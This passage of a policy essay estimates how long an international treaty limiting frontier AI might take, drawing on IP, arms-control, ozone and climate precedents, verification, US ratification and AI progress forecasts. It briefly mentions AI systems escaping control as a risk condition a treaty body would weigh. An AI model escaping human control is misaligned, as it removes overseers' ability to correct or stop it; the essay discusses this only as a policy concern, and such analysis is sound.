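| Marrakesh Treaty | October 2030 | January 2034 | 2036 |
| TRIPS | April 2034 | January 2035 | 2045 |
| Genetic resources treaty | About 2050 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Failed revision of the Paris Convention | Never | Never | Never |

The last column uses the coverage dates from the earlier history. These are the year Germany joined the Paris Convention, the year the United States joined the Marrakesh Treaty and, for TRIPS, the year India introduced patents on medicines.

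These dates are not forecasts, because they depend on where the count starts and, even more, on which treaty is used. The AI count starts from a suggestion Singapore made in a speech, whereas the TRIPS count starts from a mandate that every GATT member had accepted. If the TRIPS count started in 1978, when the United States first asked for a code on counterfeits, its timetable would give an AI treaty text in about 2042. An AI treaty would cost powerful companies far more than Marrakesh cost publishers, and so far it lacks the trade benefits and threats behind TRIPS. The table is mainly useful for showing how widely the times vary, from a little over two years to never.

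### Ozone, warships and weapons

IP treaties may also be the wrong comparison, since none of them tried to prevent a disaster. Several other treaties tried to prevent one, or at least limited something powerful states wanted to keep.

| Agreement | Talks to text | Text to entry into force | Inspections | Important states outside at first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | 3 months | 18 months | No | None of the five largest navies |
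| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | 4 years 9 months | 2 months | No | France, China |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | About 3 years | 20 months | Yes | France, China, India |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Under 3 years | 3 years | No | France, China |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Under 10 months | 15 months | No | China, India |
| START I, 1991 | 9 years | 3 years 4 months | Yes | None; it had two parties |
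| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1992 | 12½ years | 4 years 8 months | Yes | Russia, for some months |
| Kyoto Protocol, 1997 | 2 years 8 months | 7 years 2 months | No | United States |
| Paris Agreement on climate, 2015 | 4 years | 11 months | No | Russia |

The Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is the most encouraging case. A year after it entered into force, its members had to stop importing the chemicals from non-members, which gave other countries a reason to join early. A trade ban on uncertified AI products might do the same. Members can also vote by majority to tighten the limits on chemicals the treaty already covers, without new ratifications.

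But the ten months exclude earlier work. Governments had been negotiating the parent convention since January 1982, and the first limit took effect only in July 1989, seven and a half years later. China and India stayed out until the members had set up a fund to help poorer countries pay to comply. The chemical companies could also develop and sell substitutes, while a company that has to stop training larger models has no obvious substitute to sell.

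The Partial Test Ban Treaty prohibits nuclear tests in the air, under water and in space. American, British and Soviet negotiators settled it in less than two weeks in July 1963, after almost five years of talks about a complete ban. They could not agree on inspections, so they left out underground tests, the only kind that were hard to detect from abroad. All three countries kept testing underground for decades.

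The chemical and biological weapons conventions offer something close to an experiment, because diplomats had discussed the two kinds of weapon together until Britain proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons in 1969. The biological treaty had no inspections and was ready for signature in under three years. The result, according to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), was a secret Soviet programme that ran from 1973, employed more than 50,000 people and produced large amounts of anthrax and smallpox. Other governments learned how large it was only after a Soviet scientist defected in 1989.

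The Chemical Weapons Convention has some of the strictest inspections of any treaty. A member can request an inspection of another member's site at 12 hours' notice, and the other member cannot refuse. The convention took more than four times as long to negotiate. Inspections account for only part of the difference, because the Cold War also held up the talks until the Soviet Union accepted such inspections in 1987. Negotiators then took five years to finish the text, which is perhaps a better guide to how much time inspections add once both sides want an agreement.

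Climate treaties show a similar trade-off between content and speed. Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement* contrasts the Kyoto Protocol, whose strict targets probably discouraged the United States from taking part, with the Paris Agreement, under which each country chooses its own target and has no legal duty to reach it. More than 190 parties have joined the Paris Agreement, but many set weak goals and global temperatures continue to rise. An AI treaty in which every government chose its own limits might attract as many members but have little effect on the largest developers. According to the article, the United States and China probably want to restrain themselves even less on AI than on emissions.

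Most of these treaties date from the twentieth century. Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024) argues that it was easier to win support for formal treaties just after the Second World War than it is now, when governments often prefer overlapping and partly informal arrangements. If so, a treaty today would take somewhat longer than the older examples suggest.

### Inspectors and senators

A treaty limiting AI training would need much more verification than one on incident reporting, which could be useful with little. Each side would fear that the other was cheating on training limits, and verification tools such as meters built into chips are not ready.

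*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes that inspectors at first have continuous physical access to the chips in large data centres, and that technical controls later replace some of the inspectors. Inspections could begin without new hardware, since a frontier training run uses thousands of expensive chips in buildings that consume a lot of electricity. The START I treaty on nuclear missiles similarly stationed inspectors permanently outside certain factories. But the United States and the Soviet Union already had inspectors at some missile plants under a 1987 treaty, whereas neither the United States nor China has ever let the other watch its data centres.

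States could hire and train inspectors while they waited for ratifications, as they did for chemical weapons between 1993 and 1997. A reasonable guess, then, is that inspections would add two to five years to the talks and little to the time after them. The draft agreement warns that verification becomes harder the longer states wait, as chips spread, more companies learn to make them and AI speeds up its own development.

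The United States can take weeks or years to ratify a treaty, or never ratify it, because the Constitution requires the consent of two thirds of the senators present. The Senate approved the Partial Test Ban Treaty seven weeks after it was signed and the Chemical Weapons Convention after more than four years. In 1999 it rejected a treaty banning all nuclear tests. It has not approved the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which the United States signed in 2024.

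A president can avoid the two-thirds rule by asking both houses of Congress for a simple majority, as with the WTO package, but this can also be slow. American trade agreements signed since 1985 took an average of about 25 months to go from signing to implementation, and those signed since 2006 took an average of 49 months, according to Sheng Lu Fashion's *When Will TPP Take Effect?* (2015).

The president can also sign some agreements without Congress. This is much faster, but the agreements are much easier to undo. President Obama accepted the nuclear deal with Iran this way in 2015. It took effect in 2016, and President Trump left it in 2018. With that in mind, the Chinese government might ask for a vote in Congress before shutting down any training run of its own.

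### Four kinds of agreement

How long an agreement takes depends mostly on how many states it needs and whether they have to inspect one another. The ranges below run from the opening of formal talks until specific duties bind the parties. They are judgements based on the precedents and apply only if the talks succeed.

| Kind of agreement | Time to binding duties | If talks had opened in September 2026 |
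|---|---|---|
| US–China understanding without inspections | 6 months to 2 years | 2027–2028 |
| Treaty among a small group of willing states | 2 to 5 years | 2028–2031 |
| Framework convention with a first protocol | 7 to 14 years | 2033–2040 |
| Universal treaty with inspections | 8 to 17 years | 2034–2043 |

A US–China agreement could be the quickest to reach because it needs only two governments, which already meet regularly. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on their hotline in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, without a Senate vote. The incident channel that Trump and Xi announced in September 2026 could become a binding duty to report certain accidents about as quickly. Such an agreement would cover the two countries that matter most, but it would last only as long as both wanted it.

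Limits on training between the same two countries would take much longer if they depended on inspections. START took twelve and a half years from the first talks to entry into force. Its successor, New START, took less than two, from 2009 to 2011, because American and Russian inspectors had been visiting each other's bases for years. The Washington Naval Treaty was even quicker to negotiate, but it limited battleships, which took years to build and were hard to hide. A training run is much easier to hide than a battleship, although the data centre where it takes place is not.

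A small-group treaty might take about two and a half to five years. The landmine ban took two years and five months from Canada's invitation to entry into force, while the Council of Europe's convention cannot enter into force until almost five years after its mandate. The governments that signed the Paris Declaration could probably bring a treaty on testing and incident reports into force within this range. If they wanted the United States to ratify, it would probably take close to five years or longer, but without American ratification the treaty would not cover most frontier models.

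Judging by ozone and climate, an AI framework convention and its first protocol might take seven to 14 years. The ozone talks opened in January 1982, and the Montreal Protocol entered into force in January 1989. The climate talks opened in February 1991, and the Kyoto Protocol entered into force in February 2005. AI seems closer to the climate case, because the costs are large, the main countries are rivals and many people doubt the danger. Negotiating the framework and the first protocol at the same time would be quicker, but some states would then refuse to join either the framework or the protocol.

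The Chemical Weapons Convention took 17 years, which is the upper figure for a universal treaty. The lower figure assumes that the leading powers already accept inspections and that a new agency can start work as soon as the text is ready. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took under five years, but it could use an inspection agency that had existed since 1957, and it let five countries keep their nuclear weapons. The same approach to AI might let American and Chinese companies keep their models while everyone else stopped. The United States and China, whose consent is hardest to get, would then agree sooner, but most other countries would take longer.

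### What AI might do in the meantime

AI developers measure progress partly by loss, which is lower when a model better predicts text it has not seen. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published OpenAI's record in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and suggested that companies use loss for shared safety standards (Pachocki, 2026).

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, analyses 13 models since GPT-3.5. Pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. At the new rate, loss would fall as much in 13 months as it would have at the old rate in the seven years and seven months that TRIPS took to negotiate.

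The new rate may not last. *gw's Shortform* (2026), a post by a pseudonymous user of the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up this stage of training, and that two years of ordinary progress then arrived at once. This is plausible, and a few months of data cannot rule it out.

Loss can also make progress look slower than it is, because it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a capability scale and o3 scored 149.

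METR also measures the length of task that a model can complete, counted in the time a person would need. *METR Time Horizons* reports that this length doubles about every three and a half months among recent models, compared with METR's earlier estimate of seven months. The Council of Europe's negotiators took 22 months to write their convention. At the faster rate, if a model could complete a one-hour task when such talks began, its successors would be able to complete 64-hour tasks before the talks ended.

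Once AI can do nearly all of the research needed to build better AI, progress could become too fast for any negotiation, so this may be the most important date for safety. A simple forecasting model by Thomas Kwa from February 2026, listed in METR's *Notes*, predicts 99% automation of this research in about 2032. The 2025 draft agreement cites independent experts whose median dates for automated AI research range from 2028 to 2033. Such forecasts are very uncertain, and Kwa's model has only eight parameters.

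If these forecasts are roughly right, a US–China understanding or a small-group treaty could be ready in time, but a framework convention with a protocol would probably be too late, and a universal treaty almost certainly would be. A text on the Marrakesh timetable would be ready two years before Kwa's date, and one on the TRIPS timetable two years after it. If AI progress slows, the slower routes become more attractive because they can produce agreements that cover more countries and last longer.

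Negotiators would also have trouble deciding what to limit. A treaty that set a limit based on loss, a measure of a model's prediction error, would give companies a reason to rely more on reinforcement learning. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, lists three drawbacks to such a limit, though Kaplan still wants shared measures. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who was unsure about loss but preferred it to a cap on computation alone, since developers keep finding ways to do more with the same computation. Any number that negotiators write into a treaty in 2028 will probably be out of date when it enters into force, so they would do better to copy the Montreal Protocol and let members change the number by vote.

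Companies can act faster than governments. Kaplan published Anthropic's loss record 12 days after Pachocki published OpenAI's. If the leading developers agreed on limits, they could test which measures work before diplomats have to choose among them, but any developer could stop complying at any time.

### What could speed up the talks

A serious accident is the most obvious event that could speed up an agreement. The nuclear reactor at Chernobyl exploded in April 1986, and the Soviet Union at first told other countries nothing. That September, governments adopted a convention that requires states to report nuclear accidents that could affect their neighbours. It entered into force in October, six months after the explosion. Trade ministers also gave the mandate for TRIPS in September 1986, but producing a text took more than seven years.

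The International Atomic Energy Agency had published guidelines on reporting accidents the year before, so the drafters had a text to work from. This is a good reason to draft AI treaties now, even while no government is ready to sign one. But the convention only required governments to share information. They did not agree on a treaty about the safety of the reactors themselves until 1994. After an AI accident, governments might likewise agree to a reporting duty within a year but take much longer to agree on limits on training.

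Accidents can also make agreement harder. If an American model caused a disaster in China, the Chinese government might suspect an attack and cut off talks. And states that join a treaty under pressure don't always comply. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention under threat of American air strikes, within a month of a nerve gas attack near Damascus in 2013. According to Wasil and colleagues, it went on using chemical weapons.

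States can agree to apply a treaty provisionally from the day they sign it, before their parliaments have voted. The GATT worked this way for 47 years. Provisional application could take one to four years off the ranges above for governments that already have the legal power to do what the treaty requires. The American government could probably start exchanging incident reports with China at once, but without a new law it would find it much harder to order a company to stop a training run.

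Negotiators can also save time by asking for less. A treaty on incident reports does not have to wait for one on training limits, and the Partial Test Ban Treaty suggests that states can finish quickly once they drop whatever they cannot verify. But the part they drop may be the dangerous one, and signing the easier part may reduce the pressure to return to what they dropped.

### When the limits should end

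Governments may sign sooner if they know the limits are temporary. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) considers when a cap on training computation should end, assuming an agreement between China and the NATO countries. Finke examines earlier treaties on weapons, warships, climate and ozone, and finds that none set conditions for ending the whole treaty once it had achieved its purpose. Their exit terms were mostly for states that wanted to leave early.

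Finke recommends an initial term of five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the cap, covering catastrophic misuse, severe harm to society and AI systems that escape control. If the members could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the cap by two years or let it end. This partly reverses the order of the ozone treaties, in which governments first agreed to do research and added limits later. Finke would start with the limits and postpone deciding when to relax them until people understood the risks better.

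A member could also leave in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Finke bases this on the case of a non-member that suddenly obtains enough chips to catch up. The fastest frontier data centre so far took around four months to build, so members would have time to respond before the non-member could train a competing model.

A fixed term makes the agreement easier to sign and gives everyone a date to work towards. But developers that expected the cap to end could spend five years preparing larger training runs and better methods, then use them all at once, a problem with fixed terms that Finke acknowledges. The extension rule makes this worse because the cap ends unless the members agree to keep it, so a government that wants it to end only has to refuse every proposal. A safer version would keep the cap in place until the members agreed to relax it, though fewer governments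 would sign that.

Five years is also short for the work Finke has in mind. The members would have to create an organisation, wait for its proposals and then negotiate conditions on which they are likely to disagree, in about the time it took to write the Marrakesh Treaty. The four-month notice period is shorter than almost all of the negotiations described here, so if the United States or China gave notice, it would probably have left before the others agreed on how to replace the treaty.
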